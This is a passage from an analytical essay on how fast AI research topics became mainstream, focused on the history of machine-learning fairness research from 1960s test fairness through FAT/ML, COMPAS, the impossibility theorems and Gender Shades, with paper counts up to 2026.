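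Steinhardt's example was verification, which aims to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. He said it caught on among academics because two early papers found promising ways to do it and many others then tried to extend them. Adversarial examples and RLHF also seem to have spread more in this way than through a research agenda.

If three years were also about right for learning from preferences, an equivalent of the 2017 study would have appeared by 2020. TAMER and its successors already existed, and after GPT-3 companies had a strong commercial reason to look for something similar. They might have relied longer on training models to imitate good answers, and a chatbot as successful as ChatGPT might have arrived somewhat later. This is guesswork, since Steinhardt was discussing a different subject, but it is hard to imagine that nobody would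 have found the method.

If the agenda alone had been missing, the difference would probably have been even smaller. Researchers produced several other agendas in the same few years, including MIRI's in 2016 and DeepMind's classification in 2018, and by 2019 the field had settled on parts of DeepMind's. Distributional shift and safe exploration had their own literatures. The loss might have been greatest for side effects, because companies had little reason to pay for that work and the few researchers who did it came largely from the circle around the paper. The field would probably also have ended up with different terms, since people who may never have opened the paper still use "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" daily.

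## How quickly fairness became a mainstream topic

Fairness research took about three years, more than twenty, or more than fifty to become mainstream, depending on which event counts as the start and what counts as mainstream. It has no single starting point like the June 2016 paper on accidents. Shah's example is strongest if measured from a workshop in December 2014 to the first dedicated conference in February 2018.

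### An earlier wave, 1966 to 1976

Researchers who studied school and employment tests defined fairness mathematically decades before machine-learning researchers did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money. People soon asked whether admission and hiring tests broke the law. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if its predictions for a group are consistently too high or too low. Over the next ten years, other researchers proposed more than a dozen further criteria.

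Many of these criteria conflicted. In 1973, Nancy Cole suggested that a test should select the same proportion of capable people from every group. The same year, Robert Linn described a criterion under which the people selected from each group should be equally likely to succeed. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second could do well. A test that passes 80% of the capable applicants and 20% of the rest in each group satisfies Cole's criterion. It fails Linn's, because 48 of the 56 people it passes from the first group are capable (86%), compared with 24 of the 38 from the second (63%).

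In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Research on mathematical definitions of fairness stopped almost immediately afterward. Cole later wrote that the research had produced no generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair. Other researchers had concluded that choosing between criteria required a value judgment that could not be made with statistics.

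Some practical effects outlasted the research. Test designers still check whether equally able people from different groups do equally well on each question. In 1981, the US employment service began ranking job applicants only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice that Congress banned ten years later.

The testing community took up fairness and dropped it within about a decade. Machine-learning researchers later reinvented much of its work. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues introduced a criterion called equality of opportunity, which is the same as the one Cole proposed in 1973.

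### From a journal article to a conference

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems". They distinguished bias that a system inherits from society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges when people use a system in circumstances its designers did not expect. The article covered computer systems of all kinds, and machine learning then played a much smaller part in decisions about people than it does today.

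The first sustained technical work came from data mining, a neighbouring field concerned with finding patterns in large databases. In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini introduced "discrimination-aware data mining". Their method extracts rules from past decisions and checks how much a rule changes when it includes membership of a protected group. For example, if a bank refuses 10% of applicants from a certain district but 30% of the foreign workers among them, the ratio is 3. An analyst can set a limit on this ratio and flag every rule that exceeds it. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that data-mining venues published new methods for reducing bias every year from 2009 to 2022.

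Hutchinson and Mitchell date fairness research in machine learning from 2011. That year Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and three colleagues released "Fairness Through Awareness", which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Let d(a, b) be a measure of how much persons a and b differ in ways relevant to the decision, and let M(a) and M(b) be the probabilities of each outcome that the system gives them. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

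D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by only 0.1, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The difficult part is agreeing on d. This idea also had a predecessor in testing. In 1966, Robert Guion had written that people with equal chances of success in a job should have equal chances of getting it.

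Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in December 2014. The two best-known public controversies came later: the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores in 2016 and the "Gender Shades" study of face analysis in 2018.

The first dedicated conference, now called FAccT, took place in New York on 23 and 24 February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. According to FAccT's press release, there were 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 expected attendees. The release also gives the workshop's age as over four years, though the first one had been held only a little more than three years earlier. The organisers may have been counting its four annual meetings.

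It is harder to say when the founding papers became well known. In the survey of bias mitigation, publications from the early years had high average citation counts by February 2023. These counts are cumulative, so a 2009 paper could have received most of its citations after 2016, when far more people were writing about fairness.

### Was fairness mainstream by the end of 2017?

In *Deep Safety* (2017), a Future of Life Institute report on that December's NIPS conference, Victoria Krakovna wrote that "near-term AI safety is now mainstream", while long-term safety was slowly getting there. Near-term safety here included fairness, interpretability, and the security of machine-learning systems. Her evidence on fairness was a keynote by Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, which Krakovna described as being about neglected problems in the subject.

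Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) concluded in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* that the leading conferences gave ethics little attention. They searched the titles of 110,108 computing papers for words related to ethics and removed irrelevant matches by hand. They found three matching titles at NIPS in 2017, or 0.4% of its papers, and three at ICML. Across NIPS, ICML and the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, matches rose from 13 in 2015 to 18 in 2016 and 23 in 2017.

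However, their search misses most fairness research. Its keywords include "privacy", "law" and "machine bias", but not "fairness" or "discrimination", so it would not find "Counterfactual Fairness", which appeared at NIPS that year. Searching titles also misses papers that mention ethics only in the abstract. In the papers whose abstracts Prates and colleagues could search, an ethics keyword in the abstract also appeared in the title only 11.5% of the time.

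At least nine papers at NIPS 2017 were about the unfair treatment of people and had "fair", "fairness" or "discrimination" in their titles, including "On Fairness and Calibration" and "Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning". They made up a little over 1% of the just under 700 papers accepted. Some fairness papers will not have used these words in their titles, but even twice as many would be a small share.

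Krakovna's impression and the counts can both be right, because they reflect different levels of uptake. A keynote reaches thousands of people at once, so fairness was being mentioned across the field while it was still the subject of perhaps one or two papers in every hundred. Krakovna was also giving a general impression of three subjects together, and an experienced attendee's impression may be a better guide to what people were discussing than to what they were working on.

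Neighbouring fields were only just starting to study fairness. *Software Fairness* (2022), a survey of fairness research in software engineering, found that 152 papers in its sample (92.68%) dated from 2017 or later and about a dozen from earlier years.

### What the counts show after 2018

The most consistent series comes from the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The series is based on keyword searches of papers accepted by four general conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and two that specialise in the social and ethical side of AI (FAccT and AIES). The figures for 2019 to 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and those for 2025 from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). "Responsible AI" covers privacy, transparency, security and safety as well as fairness.

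| Year | Fairness and bias papers | All responsible-AI papers | Fairness as a share of responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57 | 329 | 17% |
| 2020 | 98 | 489 | 20% |
| 2021 | 150 | 644 | 23% |
| 2022 | 169 | 696 | 24% |
| 2023 | 212 | 992 | 21% |
| 2024 | 408 | 1,278 | 32% |
| 2025 | 462 | 1,521 | 30% |

Fairness papers increased eightfold in six years. Over the same period, the number of papers NeurIPS accepted rose a little less than fourfold, so the share of papers about fairness roughly doubled if the other conferences grew at a similar rate. The counts start a year after the first FAccT, too late to show whether the conference caused a jump.

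Fairness papers are still a small share of the total. In 2024, NeurIPS accepted 83 papers on fairness and bias, ICML 44 and ICLR 50, which together made up about 2% of the roughly 9,000 papers the three conferences accepted. The share at NeurIPS alone was also about 2%, compared with a little over 1% in my rough count of titles for 2017. Keyword searches usually find more papers than title counts do, so part of this modest increase may come from the difference in method.

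For responsible AI as a whole, Stanford HAI puts the share at each general conference at about 8% in 2025 and describes it as flat since 2019, but individual years vary a lot. In Stanford HAI's 2025 report, NeurIPS's share falls by about a third between 2023 and 2024, to 9.0%, while ICML's more than doubles, to 8.2%.

Authors' own descriptions of their work give a similar result. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 535 ICLR 2024 papers under the conference's category for societal considerations, which includes fairness, safety and privacy. That is about 7% of submissions, not far below the 654 papers listed under reinforcement learning. A category that large is an established part of the conference, though fairness is only one of its subjects.

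Most papers on fairness appear outside the six conferences. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, counted more than 1,000 a year by 2021 and close to 2,000 in 2023, about nine times the number at the six conferences that year. The two searches used different methods, but a gap that large suggests fairness research grew mainly in journals, applied fields and preprints. An older edition of the Stanford report, AI Index (2021), shows a similar pattern for ethics in general. The number of titles containing ethics keywords had increased significantly since 2015, but their average frequency at the major conferences remained low.

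FAccT has grown quickly too. FAT*'s call for papers, *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, gives a 25% acceptance rate for the first two conferences, which implies about 70 submissions in 2018. The later figures come from the program chairs' annual reviews, FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026).

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 70 | 17 | 25% |
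| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

FAccT submissions grew by an average of about 42% a year from 2018 to 2025, but the rest of the field was also growing quickly. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, which is about 49% a year. The large increase in papers accepted by FAccT in 2026 was also partly due to a new rule. For the first time, authors could revise and resubmit a promising paper, and 216 of the 325 accepted papers went through that process.

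FAccT's totals also include papers on topics other than fairness. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that the conference began mostly with machine-learning research on fairness, then added more law, ethics and social science each year. By 2026, the largest group of accepted papers (115) was about evaluation.

### Three years or fifty?

The table gives the time to several plausible end points. "Main conferences" means NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together.

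| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First mathematical definitions of test fairness, 1966 | First FAccT, February 2018 | about 52 years |
| "Bias in Computer Systems", 1996 | First FAccT | about 22 years |
| Discrimination-aware data mining, 2008 | First FAccT | about 9½ years |
| "Fairness Through Awareness", 2011 | First FAccT | about 7 years |
| First FAT/ML workshop, December 2014 | First FAccT | just over 3 years |
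| First FAT/ML workshop | Crawford's NIPS keynote, December 2017 | 3 years |
| First FAT/ML workshop | 1% of NIPS papers | 3 years at most |
| First FAT/ML workshop | 2% of papers at the main conferences, 2024 | about 10 years |
| First FAT/ML workshop | 5% of papers at the main conferences | not reached by 2025 |

Shah was right that fairness spread quickly, if speed is measured by how long an organised group of researchers took to get a conference and a place on the main stage. That took three years, near the fast end of his range of 1 to 10 years. Counting from the Dwork paper, it took seven years, which is still within his range but hard to call rapid in a field where methods can go out of date in two.

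Shah's estimate ran from the first warning shot, not from the first time someone described the problem. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the spread looks very slow when counted from 1996. Few machine-learning researchers in 1996 had any reason to think their own work would decide who got a loan or went to prison, so it would be odd to count those early years as a failure to respond.

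The years from 2008 to 2014 are harder for him to explain. Fairness remained a specialist interest, even though data-mining researchers already had working definitions, methods and a steady supply of papers. From 2011 there was also a widely applicable theory, whose lead author, Dwork, was well known for her work on privacy. Measuring from December 2014 leaves this period out, and we know to start there only because the topic grew after the workshop. Almost any successful topic will seem to have spread quickly if we measure from just before it took off. A sound estimate of speed would also include workshops whose topics never caught on.

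Fairness looks least mainstream when measured by its share of papers. It took about ten years to reach 2% of papers at the main conferences, and I would hesitate to call that mainstream if the word means that a large part of the field works on a subject. The word fits better if it means that nearly every researcher has heard of the subject and can publish on it without defending the choice. By that standard, fairness was probably mainstream by 2018, and certainly by 2020, when Shah made his forecast.

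Shah was forecasting majority agreement, which none of these end points involves, so even the one reached fastest is weak evidence that agreement could come within a few years.

### Fairness research since ChatGPT

Language models have since changed the focus of most of these conferences. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that the topic rose steeply from 2023 and by 2025 had overtaken reinforcement learning and deep learning as the leading topic at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Older topics still had many papers but made up a smaller share of the total.

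The AI Index's count of fairness papers almost doubled in 2024, from 212 to 408, but rose by only 13% in 2025. That year, responsible-AI papers as a whole rose by 19%, and NeurIPS accepted about 30% more papers than the year before. Responsible AI's share of papers fell at AAAI, NeurIPS and ICML and barely changed at ICLR. Since fairness grew more slowly than the rest of responsible AI, its share of papers at the general conferences probably fell slightly.

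Another sample levelled off sooner. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues collected 692 papers on AI bias from several databases for *Whose fairness?* (2026) and checked their relevance by hand. The sample has 53 papers from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. If the whole literature followed this pattern, fairness has made up a shrinking share of the field since 2023, because the field kept growing.

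The two sources differ most for 2024, when one count rose by 92% and the other by 6%. Shrestha and colleagues found part of their sample by following citations, which tends to miss recent work that few papers have cited yet. The AI Index relies on keywords, and "bias" has become a common word for many faults in language models, including some unrelated to groups of people, such as favouring the first answer in a list. I suspect the true increase was in between.

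The content of the research is changing more clearly than its volume. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that "fairness theory" was among the five topics whose paper counts fell most steeply between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. Shrestha and colleagues found that work on language models, along with general research on fairness, drove the growth after 2022. Researchers appear to be shifting from defining fairness for classifiers to studying the stereotypes that chatbots repeat.

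*LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that social bias accounted for 26% of such papers at the main language-processing conferences in the third quarter of 2022, and less than 15% in later quarters. The decline was too uneven to be statistically significant. The number of papers on bias also may not have fallen, since research on other faults, such as invented facts, was growing at the same time.

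Fairness research has become established without becoming especially broad or practical. *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences. Of these, 151 dealt with gender and 57 with race or ethnicity, while 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical one. Only 20 recommended ways to put their findings into practice.

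Judging by these figures, the number of fairness papers is probably still growing, while their share of machine-learning research probably peaked around 2023 or 2024 and has since been flat or slightly lower. There is no sign of a sudden halt like the one in 1976, and FAccT received a record number of submissions in 2026. But interest in the testing researchers' work was also at a record just before they stopped, and the disagreement over definitions that discouraged them is still unresolved.

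## What drove the growth of fairness research

Fairness may have grown from a specialist interest into a mainstream topic because prominent researchers took it up, as the two-step account suggests. Other possible causes from 2014 to 2018 include a White House report, an investigation by journalists, convenient mathematics and an audit that began as a master's thesis. These all have firm dates, so we can check whether they came before or after prominent researchers took up fairness.

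### The workshop and the White House report

The organisers of the first workshop on *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), held at NeurIPS, presented it as a response to a government request. At the start of 2014, President Obama asked for a 90-day review of big data. The report that May warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended them to, and called for more technical expertise to prevent it. The official workshop description said, "Our workshop takes up this call."

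The two founders were not yet prominent. Barocas was a postdoctoral researcher working on the ethics and policy of data analysis, and later became an assistant professor at Cornell, the post listed in the World Science Festival's speaker profile *Solon Barocas*. Hardt had finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science in 2011, the year of "Fairness Through Awareness". Hardt wrote that paper with Dwork, and so did have a close tie to an established figure.

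The White House report probably gave the founders a good argument for the workshop rather than the idea for it, because Barocas had already helped run a conference on governing algorithms at New York University in 2013. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who attended the workshop, wrote in a blog post, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that two of the speakers, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, had worked closely with civil rights groups and played an important part in the report.

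Pedreschi's group had been publishing on harmful models for three years when O'Neil left a job in 2011 to study them and write a book, but she believed that nobody else was thinking about the subject. People in different fields were evidently working on the same problem without knowing of each other, and the workshop introduced some of them. Hanna Wallach talked about pairing social scientists with machine-learning specialists. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment he had run with Anupam Datta in which fake users, identical except for gender, browsed the web. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Ed Felten, a senior computer scientist at Princeton, spoke with Josh Kroll about proving that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone.

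The participants also discussed how to get through to policymakers, and decided they needed striking examples of what could go wrong because, as mathbabe put it, "people respond to stories", especially stories about innocent victims. Journalists published a story of this kind seventeen months later.

Anti-discrimination law had less to do with the timing, since the main American statutes were decades old, but it did supply ready-made concepts. For example, if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for another, US regulators treat this as strong evidence of discrimination. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned this rule of thumb into a mathematical test for algorithms. There is less sign that funders prompted the research. Barocas had worked with a research centre on social computing that bore Intel's name, but the workshop's description cites the government's request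 and mentions no grant programme.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. American courts use such scores in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentencing. In May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. A separate article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years. They counted anyone scoring above 4 as higher risk.

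| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share labelled lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label, and the tool underestimated the risk of white reoffenders far more often than that of black reoffenders.

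Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, re-analysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected ProPublica's conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company relied on the figures in the third row of the table, which ProPublica had also reported. By those figures, a judge can read a higher-risk label in roughly the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals. COMPAS had placed 59% of black defendants in the higher-risk group. The error rates in the table imply that the figure for white defendants was about 34%.

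The story spread well beyond computer science. According to a critical 2016 column reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the study in a decision limiting the use of risk scores. Researchers were drawn to the public dispute because both sides had calculated correctly and still disagreed about whether the tool was fair.

### Why both sides could be right

Within five months, two groups had explained the disagreement mathematically. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, did it with one equation. It connects four quantities, which can be calculated separately for each racial group:

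- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who go on to reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labelled high risk.

The equation is

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

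Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend. The tool labels 65% of them, or 390 people, high risk. These are 60% of everyone it labels high risk, so it labels 650 people high risk in total, 260 of them wrongly. The other 600 people do not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 260 out of 600, or about 43%.

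In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so only 480 people reoffend. The tool labels 520 people high risk, of whom 312 reoffend and 208 do not. Since 720 people in the group do not reoffend, the false-positive rate is 208/720, or about 29%.

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in the first group who do not reoffend are 50% more likely to be labelled high-risk than those in the second. Equalising the false-positive rates would require letting the PPV or the FNR differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool that satisfied Northpointe's criterion could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

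Chouldechova did not conclude that COMPAS was fair. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, then at the table's error rates, black defendants who never reoffended would serve about 2.6 months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. The gap in false positives also persisted among people with similar criminal records who were charged only with misdemeanours. Some critics thought ProPublica should have used a cutoff of 7 instead of 4, but in a revised version Chouldechova (2017) found a significant gap at 7 too.

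Kleinberg, a professor at Cornell famous for work on networks, had published a related theorem a month before Chouldechova's first version. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive cases (here, people who reoffend).
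- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

The central argument is short. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, p. Let y be the average score of the positive cases and x that of the negative cases. Then

py + (1 − p)x = p

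The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. So no method can meet all three conditions unless it makes no mistakes or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human experts.

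Both papers mention ProPublica's investigation near the beginning, and Chouldechova used its data. She also cites a third group, led by Sam Corbett-Davies, that reached much the same conclusion at about the same time. Three groups solved the same problem within months, which suggests that the public dispute prompted all of them to work on it. Kleinberg's fame therefore seems not to have been essential to the result, though it may have helped persuade other theorists that the subject was worth their time.

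### Definitions and data that anyone could use

Hardt, Price and Srebro took a different approach in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (October 2016). They wanted a definition of fairness that developers could build into a system. A common earlier definition, demographic parity, would require a lender, for example, to approve the same share of applicants from each group. This would rule out even a perfect predictor of repayment if the groups repaid at different rates, and it would let a lender choose carefully in one group and at random in the other.

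Equality of opportunity looks only at people who deserve the good outcome. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves the loan, and A be 0 or 1 according to the applicant's group. The condition is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

One definition of fairness requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would default.

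Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 600. Of the people who would repay, 80% in one group qualify, compared with 60% in the other. The lender could satisfy equality of opportunity by lowering the cutoff for the second group until 80% of its good borrowers qualify. More people who would default will also qualify, and the lender will bear the cost of their defaults until it can better predict who will repay. Hardt and colleagues considered this an advantage because it gives the lender, which has the power to improve the predictions, a reason to do so.

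The adjustment happens after training, so a company does not have to rebuild its model or even understand how it works. It needs only past scores, outcomes and group membership. But tests that use only this information cannot distinguish between two situations that produce identical statistics, even when most people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

This paper was probably influenced less by ProPublica's investigation than the other two were. It appeared at NIPS in December 2016, but submissions had closed in May, around the time the investigation was published. Its introduction cites a 2014 White House report and a later one that called for "equal opportunity by design", though authors often cite topical reports to justify work they would have done anyway.

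Neither the criterion nor the conflict between criteria was new, as the testing researchers' history shows. But a student in 2017 could take a one-line definition, download ProPublica's data and compare a new method with published ones, without a court's permission or access to Northpointe's software. The impossibility results also left obvious follow-up questions, such as how much accuracy a tool must lose to bring different groups' error rates within a few points of each other.

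Once fairness offered tractable problems, the field no longer depended on researchers caring a great deal about it, though they may have. For example, *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) proposed a condition inspired by equality of opportunity, and *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. Verification, Steinhardt's example, spread in the same way.

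When many papers use the same dataset, its errors also spread. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the journalists applied a cutoff date incorrectly and so kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample. This raised the sample's reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the main finding still holds. But every paper that had used the inflated rate, or the predictive values that depend on it, repeated the error.

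### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began examining commercial face analysis in 2016 for her master's thesis at MIT, after she had trouble getting face-detection software to work on her own face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that followed, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Her coauthor, Timnit Gebru, was then an early-career researcher at Microsoft.

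Existing test sets could hide the problem, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
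|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified a fifth of darker-skinned women, a gap that its overall error rate of 6.3% obscured. Poor photographs could not fully explain the gap. The South African portraits were of consistent quality and included people of many skin types, yet every mistake the product made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

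The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017, before publishing them with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's fell from 34.7% to about 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

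This is unusually direct evidence of changed practice, and the contrast with Amazon and Kairos strengthens the case that naming the companies mattered. But the comparison isn't controlled. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew how the auditors had built the test, and could have prepared for similar portraits without fixing the same fault elsewhere.

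Gender Shades came too late to explain the field's early growth, since Buolamwini and Gebru presented it at the first FAccT. Its main contribution was to extend the subject further into computer vision, where they had found only a handful of earlier studies of this kind. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* counts more than 3,400 citations of the paper. People also needed no mathematics to see what was wrong with a product that failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

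In 2017 Gebru founded Black in AI with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe and others to bring more Black researchers into the field. Having more researchers from the groups that biased systems harmed could well lead to more research on that harm. But the organisation was too new to have caused the surge of 2016 and 2017, and separating its later effect from the general growth of fairness research would require following its members' work over time.

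### Did the mathematics narrow the concern?

One objection to this history is that machine-learning researchers accepted fairness only after shrinking it to something they already knew how to study. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to courts, workplaces and other institutions, and that calling a piece of software fair is a category error. They describe five traps for researchers who forget this:

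- Framing: they study the software and leave out the people who act on its output.
- Portability: they move a solution from one setting, such as hiring, to another where fairness requires something else.
- Formalism: they expect a formula to capture an idea that people legitimately dispute.
- Ripple effects: they overlook how the software changes the behaviour of those around it.
- Solutionism: they never ask whether the software should exist.

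To see how the first trap works, suppose a risk tool flags 30% of harmless defendants in each of two groups, so it passes a test of equal false-positive rates. Judges then detain 90% of the flagged defendants from one group but 60% from the other. As a result, the courts lock up 27% of harmless defendants in the first group and 18% in the second, even though the tool's false-positive rate is the same for both.

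Selbst and colleagues warn that a problem can look solved because a group of experts has defined it narrowly. They understood the technical work. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write the 2015 paper that expressed the 80% rule mathematically, and Friedler had presented their joint research at the first FAT/ML workshop. Ghosh and Wilson later found that most papers on bias define it only technically, which also suggests that the warning was fair.

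In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism but think that formal work can still help people who want deeper reforms. Anyone building a model has to state its goal exactly, which gives others something definite to oppose. A government that wants to protect families from sudden losses of income, for example, could try to minimise the number who fall into hardship or the risk for the worst-off family. Both goals sound reasonable, but in some cases they rank households for help in exactly opposite orders, and an official who promises only to "help those in need" can avoid choosing between them.

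Abebe and colleagues also value mathematics for showing what cannot be done. The impossibility results show that no better algorithm will end the disparities in risk scoring while base rates differ, which might lead a court to reconsider whether to use the scores. Abebe and colleagues also describe a case in which US immigration officials wanted an algorithm to predict whether visa applicants would become contributing members of society. Computing researchers told the officials that no method could reliably measure this, and the officials later dropped the plan.

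The same authors acknowledge a danger in this approach. If critics complain only that a tool is inaccurate, its makers can respond by making it more accurate. Equalising the accuracy of face recognition across races does not address the objection that the police should not use it, and might make wider surveillance easier to defend.

The reply shows that formal work can serve broad aims, but not that most researchers use it that way. The narrowing seems to have contributed a good deal to the field's growth. A graduate student could publish a method for equalising error rates without first deciding what justice requires of a bail system, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" let people study accidents without taking a position on superintelligence.

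### Did prominent researchers lead or follow?

The main events, in order, are:

| Date | Event | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | "Fairness Through Awareness" | Dwork, already eminent, with Hardt and others |
| May 2014 | White House report on big data | Officials, with help from civil rights advocates |
| December 2014 | First FAT/ML workshop | Barocas and Hardt, both early in their careers |
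| May 2016 | COMPAS investigation | Journalists |
| September 2016 | Theorem on risk scores by Kleinberg and colleagues | Two eminent professors and a doctoral student |
| October 2016 | Papers by Chouldechova and by Hardt and colleagues | Mostly researchers early in their careers |
| February 2018 | Audit by Buolamwini and Gebru | A graduate student and an early-career researcher |

The best case that prominent researchers led the growth of fairness research begins with Dwork, whose 2011 paper gave the subject a theory that computer scientists respected, three years before the White House report. One of its authors later founded the workshop and wrote the most widely usable definition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an economist at Harvard, then lent their reputations to what could have remained a dispute between a newsroom and a software company. Personal ties also helped the subject spread.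 Raghavan and Abebe both studied under Kleinberg, and all three later joined Barocas in writing the defence of formal work. Even the junior researchers benefited from being at prestigious institutions. The *New York Times* covered Gender Shades, but it might not have covered an identical audit by a student at an unknown university.

The other reading is that senior researchers mostly joined work that others had started. Dwork's standing did not make fairness a large topic between 2011 and 2014, and two early-career researchers organised the first workshop. Kleinberg's theorem responded to the COMPAS investigation. A master's student produced the most effective demonstration of harm in a commercial product. On this reading, journalists and advocates drew attention to the harm, and younger researchers built a field that senior researchers could enter at little risk.

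The second reading fits the dates better, particularly in 2016. If the concern had spread from prominent researchers to everyone else, less famous researchers should have responded to ProPublica noticeably later than Kleinberg did. But Chouldechova's paper followed his within about a month, and the two groups worked independently. A public event that reached senior and junior researchers at the same time is a simpler explanation. Shah is right that a visible failure can set off rapid change, but in this case the change didn't depend on persuading prominent people first.

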